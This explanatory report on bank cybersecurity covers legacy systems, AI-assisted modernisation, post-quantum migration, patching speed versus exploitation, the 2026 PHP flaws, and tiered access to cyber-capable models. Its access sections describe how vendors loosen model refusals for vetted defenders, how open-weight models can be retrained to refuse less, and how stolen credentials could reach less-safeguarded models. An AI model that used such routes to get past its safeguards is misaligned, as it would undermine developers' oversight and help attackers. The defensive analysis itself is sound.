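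At the bank in the transfer example, the obvious step is to isolate the core through segmentation. Engineers would put the queue and the core on a separate part of the network and allow connections only from the payment service. The old reporting tool would still have flaws, but it could no longer reach the queue. Segmentation protects the core from most intruders without changing its COBOL code, but it can't isolate the core completely because the core still has to receive payments.

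Next, the bank can restrict what each person and program may do. The payment service would have to authenticate itself with every message, and it would be allowed to process customer payments below a set amount but not, say, to change account limits. Staff who maintain the core would get access for a few hours at a time. Adrian and colleagues note that the great majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes. Tight permissions matter more against such attacks than a virus scanner does.

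An old core banking system may keep poor security records, but engineers can monitor its traffic from outside. They might compare each payment the core posts with the list of payments that passed the fraud checks, and set off an alarm if a payment appears only in the core's records. An attacker may move within minutes, so the monitoring system should hold the suspicious payment automatically and let a person review it afterwards.

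Adrian and colleagues concede that these controls can be expensive and difficult to put in place. To segment its network, a bank must know which programs legitimately communicate with each other, so hidden dependencies are a problem here too. A wrong rule can stop payments as effectively as an attack. Segmentation also weakens over time as engineers open connections to fix urgent problems and forget to close them.

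### Modernising old code with AI

Compensating controls give the bank more time, but it still has a system that few people understand. AI might help by explaining the old code, writing tests for it or translating it into a newer language. Companies that sell modernisation favour this argument. S&P Global quotes Radi El Haj, chief executive of the payment technology supplier RS2, calling Mythos Preview a wake-up call for banks to modernise faster.

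Morgan Stanley offers one of the few cases with numbers. In January 2025 it introduced a tool based on OpenAI's models that turned old code into plain-English specifications, from which its developers could write new programs. By June the tool had processed nine million lines and, by the bank's estimate, saved 280,000 hours of work. This implies that developers without the tool would have worked through about 32 lines an hour, a believable speed for somebody trying to understand unfamiliar code. But the bank published no comparison with a team working without the tool, and the figure covers understanding the old code, not replacing it safely.

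Google published a more detailed account the same year, though it wasn't about banking. Three of its developers carried out 39 code migrations over twelve months, mostly to make room for longer identification numbers. A language model wrote about three-quarters of the 595 resulting changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half the usual time. Models have improved a lot since then. But Google had thorough automated tests to catch mistakes, which a bank with a forty-year-old core system may not have.

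Those mistakes can be small but expensive. Suppose an old COBOL program records interest every day in whole pence. At 3.2% a year, a balance of 2,000 pounds earns 17.53 pence a day. COBOL drops the fraction unless the programmer specifies rounding, so the customer gets 17 pence. A translated program that rounds to the nearest penny would pay 18. Across five million such accounts, the bank would pay out an extra 50,000 pounds a day. The new code might look cleaner, and it would pass any test that checked only for a sensible answer.

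The safest remedy is to run the old and new programs on the same real transactions for months and investigate every difference. Some differences will be old bugs that customers or other programs now depend on, and a person at the bank has to decide which to keep. AI makes the code and tests cheaper to write, but it doesn't do much to shorten the months of parallel running. The new system also needs its own security review, because modern languages and cloud services bring different flaws.

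A bank's move to a new system can fail even when the data transfers successfully, as happened at the British bank TSB. TSB had been part of Lloyds and still rented Lloyds' systems after the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Over one weekend in April 2018, it moved about five million customers to a new platform based on Sabadell's. The platform failed under real use. Up to 1.9 million people couldn't get into their accounts, and some customers saw other people's details. TSB did not return to normal until December.

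Criminals exploited the confusion, and TSB's chief executive told Parliament that 1,300 customers had lost money to fraud. The bank put its losses from the episode at about 330 million pounds, and in 2022 regulators fined it another 48.65 million. A law firm's investigation found that TSB had tested the platform's performance in only one of its two data centres. None of this involved AI or a cyberattack. The episode is a good reason to move customers in small groups and keep the old system ready, but not to avoid modernising altogether, since staying on Lloyds' systems had its own costs.

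### Old cryptography

The payment gateway in the transfer example uses public-key cryptography to sign each payment, so that the plumber's bank can tell it is genuine. Public-key cryptography also lets a phone and a bank agree on a secret key over the open internet. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are thought to be impossible to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve the ones in common use. In 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that are based on different problems.

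Until recently, banks could treat migration to post-quantum cryptography as a problem for the 2030s. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately because of advances in mathematical research. US agencies added that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the government the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

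Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement where the warning had come from. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there and no ordinary patch will remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

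Withholding the details protects organisations that have yet to migrate, but it means a bank knows that some of its cryptography is weaker than it thought without knowing which part. The bank can't fix the affected systems first, so it has to find all its public-key cryptography and plan to replace all of it. The replacements already exist, which is rarely true when someone discovers a software flaw.

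The joint statement describes the weaknesses in current cryptography as unrelated to the four papers Anthropic had published on mathematical advances made with AI. One of those papers concerned a problem underlying the new post-quantum standards, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the paper posed no practical threat to them, as Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported. A cautious bank can combine an old cryptographic method and a new one in the same connection, so that an attacker has to break both to read the traffic.

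Cryptography is hard to replace in old banking systems because programmers often wrote the algorithm directly into the software, or the bank bought hardware that supports no other. New signatures may also be too large for old records. A common signature today takes up 64 bytes, whereas the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature takes up 2,420. If a record has a fixed space for the old signature, the bank has to change the record's format and every program that reads it. The bank also can't complete the switch until the other banks on its payment network can check the new signature.

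The deadline for migration depends on what the cryptography protects. For secrets, the mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that a bank will migrate too late if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years migration will take and *z* is the number of years until someone can break the encryption. A bank whose mortgage records must stay secret for ten years and whose migration will take eight is already late if someone can break the encryption in less than eighteen years. An attacker can copy the encrypted data now and read it later, and Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argues that adversaries are already collecting encrypted financial traffic. For payment signatures, a bank needs to stop accepting the old ones before someone learns to forge them, because a thief could then create new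 payments. Forging the signature on a payment that settled years ago achieves little.

The dates that authorities have set are years apart.

| Organisations | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migrate their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Swiss financial firms | Have a migration roadmap | Mid-2027 |
| British organisations | Assess systems and plan migration | 2028 |
| US federal government | Meet earlier migration deadlines | 2030 |
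| Hong Kong banks | Be fully prepared | 2030 |
| British organisations | Upgrade priority systems | 2031 |
| British organisations | Complete migration | 2035 |

The Swiss date comes from guidance by the regulator FINMA, which *FINMA Quantum Guidance* (Ivezic, 2026) analyses. The American date comes from two executive orders, which *Trump moves up federal quantum-encryption deadlines* (Pape, 2026) describes. Hong Kong's date is a target its monetary authority has set for the sector, which scored only 2.3 out of 10 on the authority's first readiness index, according to *Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats* (Ye, 2026). FINMA's survey also found financial firms without action plans or concrete strategies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. Meghji thinks the hardest deadline for American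 banks will come from foreign supervisors and Swift rather than Washington.

British banks have had mixed signals about timing. On 1 December Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, told Parliament that they should make contingency plans for weaknesses in cryptography. The NCSC kept its 2035 timetable. A day later the Bank of England told lenders at a meeting to move faster, according to two unnamed people cited in *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (The News International, 2026). *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) had reported on 30 November that the Bank pressed for speed at an industry roundtable. For a bank that needs several years just to find and test everything, 2035 now looks like a poor date to plan around, at least for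 the systems that sign payments.

Quinn (2026) reports in *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul* that the overhaul will cost the industry billions of dollars. It also needs the same engineers who patch and modernise old systems. HSBC has paused all non-mandatory system changes until the end of 2026 and moved its available technology staff to cyber defence, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026). HSBC's chief information officer said no particular incident had prompted the decision. A pause of a few weeks should do little harm, but if banks keep postponing the replacement of old systems to deal with urgent threats, they will have to defend those systems for longer.

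## The race between fixing a flaw and exploiting it

HSBC paused other system changes to concentrate on security. But a security patch also changes a live system, so a bank puts it through many of the same checks. Attackers may already be using the flaw during those checks.

### How a repair moves through a bank

The batch-payment program from the earlier example checks only the first account in each file. Suppose the software company warns a bank about this flaw before a patch is ready. An engineer at the bank first has to confirm that the warning applies by finding every copy of the program, checking which version each one is, and learning whether the bank uses files that draw on several accounts. This might take an hour with a good inventory, but it could take a week if the inventory is incomplete. Other warnings will arrive in the meantime, and some will be false alarms.

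The security team then ranks the flaw against everything else that needs repair. This one should come near the top, because the program moves money and business customers reach it over the internet. But the bank can't see the source code, so it has to wait for the supplier's patch. If the bank had written the program, its own programmers would fix the flaw, provided one of them still understood the code.

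When the patch arrives, testers install it on a copy of the bank's systems and run old payment files through it. They need to include files from the end of the month and the end of the tax year, because some jobs run only then. A committee from the affected departments then has to approve the change. It may meet once a week, and it will want to know how the bank would return to the old version if the patch failed.

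Engineers install the patch during a maintenance window, when the bank can stop the program without disturbing many customers, perhaps between two and five on a Sunday morning. If Saturday's overnight processing finishes late, they miss the window and may have to wait another week. After installing the patch, they check that the program rejects the dangerous file, that legitimate files still go through, and that every copy of the program has the patch. If they forget the copy in the backup data centre, the flaw will return when the bank switches to that copy.

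Very little of this time is spent writing code, so a model that could write the patch in minutes would not shorten it much by itself. The consultancy Crowe expects small technology teams, legacy platforms and limited maintenance windows to make repair deadlines harder for financial firms to meet. After reviewing several firms, the FCA suggested that they look for bottlenecks in confirming flaws, repairing them, testing patches and installing changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

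The slow steps help prevent a faulty patch from causing disruption itself. Suppose payroll offices have always left the leading zeros off account numbers, and the old program accepted them. The patched program compares each number with a list, finds no match and rejects the files. Several thousand people then go unpaid on Friday, even though no one attacked the bank. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

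### How quickly attackers use a flaw

The best-known figures on time to exploit come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created, according to Tom's Hardware, by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF use its data as evidence that this time has shortened markedly. The Clock covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, roughly 1.5% of published flaws. For each one, it counts the days from publication in the public catalogue to the first confirmed attack. Its zero-day rate is the share of these flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication.

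The table shows yearly figures from ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* alongside figures from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, so a negative number means attacks typically began before a patch existed. The Mandiant figures come from a compilation in *The find-fix asymmetry* by the blogger xm4ch1ne (2026).

| Year | Exploited flaws in the Clock | Median days | Mean days (extremes removed) | Zero-day rate | Mandiant, days from patch |
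|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 63 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 44 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 32 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 5 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | −1 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% | −7 (estimate) |
| 2026, to 11 May | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | not available |

Both series show a fall, but from very different starting levels. The Clock's early figures are probably far too high. It often uses the date the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a flaw as the date of the first attack, and CISA's list began only in November 2021. A flaw that attackers used within a week in 2018 could therefore appear to have gone unexploited for three years. The Clock corrects for this where it can, using the dates when exploit code appeared.

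The Clock's recent figures have the opposite problem because they can't yet include long intervals. The Clock groups flaws by the year in their catalogue number, and a flaw published on 1 January 2026 could show an interval of at most 130 days by 11 May. If attackers first use that flaw in 2029, the 2026 average will rise. StackHawk, which sells security testing, reports that the mean for 2026 has since fallen below zero, but warns that the figure covers only part of the year.

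Jericho (2026) adds in *Zero Day Clock* that the public catalogue doesn't record when a flaw actually became public, and that the Clock's website defined its own measure in two different ways. The Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while the commercial database Jericho works on had 89. He thinks the chart mostly reflects skewed data, but he also expects AI to shorten the time needed to write difficult exploits.

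Attackers now seem to often use a flaw within days of its publication, or before it. The claim that this used to take years is much weaker. Mythos Preview can't have caused most of the fall, because the Clock's median was already down to about five days for flaws from 2023. Frontier models may shorten the time for flaws that attackers learn about from the patch. Google's threat intelligence team, which StackHawk cites, found that attackers had used 12% of such flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The other 44% took longer, and a model that writes exploits overnight could let attackers use many of those sooner.

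### More flaws published, a smaller share repaired

The number of published flaws is rising too. Aldasoro and colleagues counted those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, which usually means an attacker can easily do great damage. About seven a day appeared in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026, a period of only seven weeks. The researchers think Mythos and other new models may have contributed, but warn that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

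A rise in the number of published flaws can be good news, because the flaws existed before anyone published them. The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg was more dangerous while no defender knew about it. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos Preview announcement, which mostly means that its developers removed many more mistakes. Firefox normally updates itself, so its users get the fixes quickly. A bank benefits from a patch only after its engineers have tested it, got it approved and installed it, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime.

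There is some evidence that organisations were already falling behind before Mythos. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from October 2024 to November 2025. Exploited flaws started 31% of breaches, up from 20% in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. In finance and insurance the figure was 22%, just ahead of phishing at 20%.

Verizon also measured repairs of what it calls critical vulnerabilities, meaning flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use. Its figures therefore aren't comparable with the BIS count. Organisations fully repaired 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. According to CISO Platform, the median organisation had 16 such flaws to repair, up from 11, and even organisations with strong programmes had 60–70%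 of cases open after a week.

Applying Verizon's percentages to the median organisation, it would have fully repaired about four flaws in each year (38% of 11 and 26% of 16). This calculation is rough because the percentages describe all organisations together, but it is consistent with teams doing about as much work as before while the number of flaws grew. The figures don't show that security teams became slower or lazier.

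### Illustration: exposed days

Let *P* be the number of days from a patch's release until a bank has installed it, and *E* the number of days from that release until attackers first use the flaw. The bank is exposed for *P* − *E* days if that number is positive, and for zero days otherwise. *E* is negative if attackers use the flaw before the patch is released.

The table uses three of Mandiant's values for *E*, plus zero. One of the three repair times, 43 days, is Verizon's median for all industries, and the other two are invented.

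| Attackers start after | Bank patches in 43 days | Bank patches in 10 days | Bank patches in 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 0 exposed days | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 38 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 days | 43 | 10 | 2 |
| −7 days | 50 | 17 | 9 |

For a bank that takes 43 days to patch, most of the added exposure came when the time attackers took fell from 63 days to five. A further fall to zero adds only five exposed days. The fast bank was safe by this measure when attackers took five days, but it no longer is when they take none. In the last row, even a bank that installed the patch the moment it appeared would have had seven exposed days. Patching can't remove those, so the bank needs other defences that work against a flaw nobody has reported.

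A bank can have exposed days without a break-in, because *E* marks the first attack anywhere in the world and the attackers may not reach that bank for months, or ever. AI could shorten this delay too, by letting one group attack many targets at once.

### Illustration: a backlog with a fixed team

A bank's backlog of flaws grows each day by the number that arrive minus the number its team repairs. Suppose 10 arrive each working day and the team can repair 12, so it keeps up. Arrivals then double to 20, perhaps partly because the bank has started searching its own code with Mythos. With the same team, the backlog now grows by eight a day.

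| Working days since arrivals doubled | Flaws waiting | Wait for a new arrival, if the team works in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 160 | 13 working days |
| 60 | 480 | 40 working days |

After 12 weeks of the surge, a new flaw waits eight weeks before anyone starts on it. If arrivals then drop back to 10 a day, the team can clear only two old flaws a day, so the backlog takes 240 working days, or 48 weeks, to clear. To avoid any backlog, the bank would have needed two-thirds more capacity from the first day of the surge.

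In practice, one patch often repairs several flaws, but a single flaw may affect hundreds of machines. The team can also repair the most urgent flaws first. If four of the 20 new flaws each day are urgent, it can repair those the same day and still have time for eight others. The backlog grows just as fast, but the flaws in it are less urgent.

### Ways to shorten the window

This makes ranking the cheapest improvement, as long as the bank ranks by the right things. A severity score describes a flaw in general and doesn't account for where a particular bank uses the software. Luxembourg's financial regulator has told firms to consider real exposure and the likelihood of exploitation as well as severity scores, according to GRC Report's *AI Is Collapsing the Time Between Vulnerability & Attack, Luxembourg Regulator Warns*. The FCA's criteria also include existing protections, the business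 service at risk, and whether an attacker could combine the flaw with others. Combinations are difficult for any ranking system to handle, because models that chain flaws together can exploit two that each looked minor. A bank can fix low-ranked flaws later but shouldn't drop them from the queue.

FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial firms share information about threats, advises members in its *Sector Risk Advisory* to patch internet-facing systems before internal ones. Its later *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* recommends automating the ranking of findings so that the worst reach the right team immediately.

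Automated testing can save days at the next stage. A bank might replay 100,000 past payments through the old and patched programs overnight and look only at the differences. Replaying salary files would have caught the missing zeros. Building such a test for an old system takes months, so the bank has to do it before the emergency. The bank can also install the patch on one server first, send that server a small share of the payments, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for websites and payment services that run on many servers, but is much harder with a core system that keeps a single set of accounts.

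A bank that accepts planned downtime can patch a flaw without waiting for Sunday morning. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, wants patching outside the usual windows and more tolerance of planned downtime, which it regards as a sign of responsible security rather than failure. Customers who know on Tuesday that batch payments will close for two hours on Wednesday evening can usually work around the closure. But bank managers whose targets reward only uninterrupted service have a good reason to delay patching. FS-ISAC therefore recommends that the targets of those who run each system give patching speed as much weight as system performance.

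Temporary shielding helps when no patch exists or the bank can't install one yet. In the batch-payment case, a filter in front of the program could reject any file that names more than one account. Engineers could probably add that rule in an hour. Honest customers would lose the feature for a while, and an attacker might construct a multi-account file that the filter fails to recognise. FS-ISAC warns members not to assume that such controls are enough, and wants them to end long-standing exceptions to patching where a patch is available.

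Whether a bank should patch a flaw immediately or test the patch first depends heavily on how exposed the machine is. For example, installing a patch tonight might carry a 3% chance of an outage costing £1 million. A week of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%, but leave a 1% chance of a theft costing £10 million during the week. Patching tonight would then have an expected cost of £30,000, against £105,000 for waiting. If the flaw were on an internal machine where the chance of theft was only 0.1%, waiting would have an expected cost of £15,000 and be the better choice. Nobody at a bank knows these probabilities so precisely, but an estimate is still better than applying one deadline to every flaw.

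The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which British financial firms work with the authorities, published guidance on frontier AI in June 2026. The group expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours, with firms weighing speed against the effect on services, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, but the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury have told firms to keep up with CMORG's publications. Supervisors in several countries are also asking for faster repairs.

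A bank whose approval committee meets once a week can't repair a flaw within hours. CMORG therefore wants firms to agree emergency approval routes in advance and to use compensating controls when they can't patch immediately, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). It also wants a firm's statement of acceptable risk to explicitly support quick repairs, including the interruptions they may cause. An engineer deciding overnight whether to switch off a payment service then knows that the board has already accepted that possibility. CMORG also asks firms to prepare for large coordinated rounds of patching across connected systems, where planned downtime at one bank may cause payments to fail at another.

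The targets are reasonable for websites and other software that a bank can test and replace quickly. They generally look unrealistic for old core systems, where trying to meet them might cause more outages than it prevents. A bank would do better to set fast targets for the layers around the core and protect the core itself with segmentation and monitoring.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

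Banks had to make this choice in October, after researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. Nearly 70% of websites needed an update, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). The flaws could let an attacker take over a server. Because they were in PHP itself, an attack could work before the website's own code started to run, so even a carefully written site was vulnerable.

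PHP's maintainers warned users on the evening of 20 October to prepare for an urgent update and released it the next day. But details had leaked before the patches were ready. Several security companies detected exploitation attempts before the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). The earliest dated from 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). If those attempts count as the start of the attacks, *E* was −4, and a bank that patched within a day was still exposed for five days.

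Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, added firewall rules at 3:02 a.m. UTC on 21 October. Its chief executive said the company had seen thousands of attempted break-ins in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that day (Evertiq, *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws*, 2026). The security company watchTowr told Greig (*Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026) that attackers were using tools written with the help of AI and that none had yet succeeded, though it didn't expect that to last long.

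Financial firms were among those that chose to interrupt their services. In Japan, Nomura suspended some internet services, and MUFG Bank stopped taking online applications for investment trust accounts. Mizuho Bank and Daiwa Securities carried out emergency maintenance, according to Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026). Shizuoka Bank said it would temporarily shut down its website and banking app. Two regional banks restricted parts of their websites, according to Fukuoka Now's *Fukuoka websites suspend services over PHP security flaws* (2026).

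By 22 October the Japanese government had received no reports of damage. The Japanese Bankers Association had found no effect on settlement between banks, according to 钱 (2026), in *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务*. The association of German savings banks saw no effect either. IT Finanzmagazin's *PHP2Shell-Sicherheitslücken bedrohen weiterhin auch Banken und Finanzdienstleister* (2026) explains that banks usually keep core and payment systems separate from public websites. It adds that banks use PHP in customer portals and that their suppliers use it too, so an attacker might still have obtained login details or other sensitive data.

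For the banks that interrupted services, fixing this kind of flaw was well worth a day without some online services. The decision was fairly easy because payments between banks could continue. It would have been much harder if the flaw had been in the message queue or the core banking system.

The emergency patches also didn't cover PHP 8.1 and older, which PHP's maintainers no longer update but many servers still run. Their owners had to move to a newer version, which can break an old website, or find protection elsewhere. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another flaw, which could let attackers run their own code and did not get an emergency patch.

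## Who gets the strongest models, and on what terms

The researchers who found the PHP flaws used AI. A bank that wants to search its own software in the same way can buy the safeguarded versions of the strongest models as easily as anyone else, but the safeguards block work that security staff often need to do, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. To use a model for that work, the bank needs the developer's approval, and for part of June 2026 it also needed the US government's approval.

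### A closed list

Anthropic itself picked the members of Project Glasswing, which began with eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. This included penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

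Tech Jack Solutions reports that a confidentiality agreement at first stopped members from telling anyone outside the programme about the flaws they found. Anthropic relaxed the agreement in May to let members tell other companies' security teams, open-source maintainers and the public. Before then, a bank outside the programme might have been running software that a member knew was unsafe.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would do the most harm, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before it got the model. These criteria favour a software supplier or a payment network over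 an ordinary bank. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to CP24's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026), but Crisanto and colleagues list Swift and the New York Stock Exchange among the organisations with access.

Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. Choosing them one at a time would be impractical.

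### Checked identity

OpenAI lets defenders apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which it launched two months before Mythos Preview appeared (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and OpenAI loosens the safeguards for those it approves.

In May OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with a published flaw in a common web framework. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and tested it on a practice server, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run it against a live website. OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

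OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a tier called Blue, for most defensive work with general models, and a tier called Red, which adds models trained for security research. OpenAI restricts its models both by screening requests with separate filters and by training the models themselves to refuse some requests. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still completed only 2% of a set of high-risk requests, compared with 1.5% with the filters on. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. OpenAI chose those requests to be difficult cases, so Blue could still be useful for reviewing code or investigating an incident. A bank whose own staff attack its systems to test them would need Red.

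By late November the rules had become stricter for the newest models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, and a company needs Red to loosen them. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, they may use it only for internal work, and no purchase or contract guarantees access. GPT-5.5-Cyber is open only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its API on 1 February 2027. Banks that obtained it in the spring will need approval for a successor.

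A thief who stole an approved bank employee's login might get a model with fewer safeguards than the public one, because an identity check shows only who opened the account. OpenAI has therefore required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September.

### A public model beside a restricted one

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach over the summer. In June it released Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. In August it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a user can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches can't do that. This was probably enough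 for a bank checking its own code, but the product scans only code that the customer owns, so it would not have helped with a supplier's closed program.

On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier application scheme and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier. The table uses the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
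|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

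All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that depend on the tier. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. A bank doesn't qualify for this tier just because it is critical infrastructure. Anthropic's examples of suitable work include testing the systems that transfer money between banks. To apply for Red Team Access, a bank's testing team must document the bank's security programme and the team's own experience, and its members must pass background checks. If the bank hires outside testers, their firm has to apply, and it needs separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

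Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse. That data could include a bank's private source code and a list of flaws it has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans an option that leaves the data in storage the customer controls, but has not yet made it generally available.

### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model makes one decision about access, when it publishes the parameters. After that, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without applying for access, and the developer can't see what they do or take the model back. Users can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests. A licence may forbid some uses, but criminals are unlikely to obey it.

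A bank that runs its own copy of a model can keep its code on its own machines, and no company or government can switch that copy off. But the bank's engineers have to run and secure the model themselves, and the developer's misuse monitoring won't help if an employee or an intruder uses the model to attack the bank.

### What the models cost

Prices fell enough during 2026 that they are unlikely to stop a bank from using these models. Suppose a bank scans a large codebase, using a billion input tokens and 50 million output tokens. At list prices, without the discount for repeated text, the scan would cost the following.

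| Model | Input, dollars per million tokens | Output, dollars per million tokens | Cost of the scan (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 | 125 | 31,250 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10 | 50 | 12,500 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 | 6,500 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 12.50 | 75 | 16,250 |

The Mythos 5 prices come from LLM Reference, those for GPT-5.5 from Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, and those for GPT-5.6-Cyber from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI did not publish a price for GPT-5.5-Cyber at launch. Even the most expensive scan costs less than a few months of a security engineer's salary, and the bank will need several engineers to deal with what the scan finds.

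### How access reached banks

JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named in April, but other banks also had access. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley told analysts in mid-April that their banks did. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Citigroup was testing the model and that Bank of America had been part of Glasswing from the start. At least five large American banks therefore probably had Mythos Preview within two weeks of the announcement. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European institution that did.

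British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos at the end of May, when Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said it had not yet been worked out (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). On 1 June, Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands GPT-5.5-Cyber Access to UK Banks Amid Anthropic's Restrictions* that nine British banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber instead. Miller says Anthropic barred British and European banks, but Bailey's wording suggests that talks were unfinished, and Bailey was better placed to know.

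In the euro area, OpenAI's first known financial customers for the scheme were the Spanish bank BBVA and the German broker Scalable Capital, which Vijestko (2026) listed on 12 May. The June expansion of Glasswing reached France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Japan, among other countries. Crisanto and colleagues name no euro-area or Japanese banks among its members, though some may have joined without announcing it.

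| Institution | Access known by | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | 7 April | Mythos Preview |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Mid-April | Mythos Preview |
| Bank of America, Citigroup (unnamed sources) | 21 April | Mythos Preview |
| BBVA | 12 May | OpenAI's trusted access |
| Nine British banks | 1 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Swift, New York Stock Exchange | 2 June | Mythos Preview |
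| Japanese banks | No bank named | Glasswing reached Japan on 2 June |

Small banks mostly had to wait for their suppliers. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access. Broadridge, which supplies technology to many financial firms, joined Glasswing in June. If Broadridge repairs its own products, its customers benefit without using Mythos themselves.

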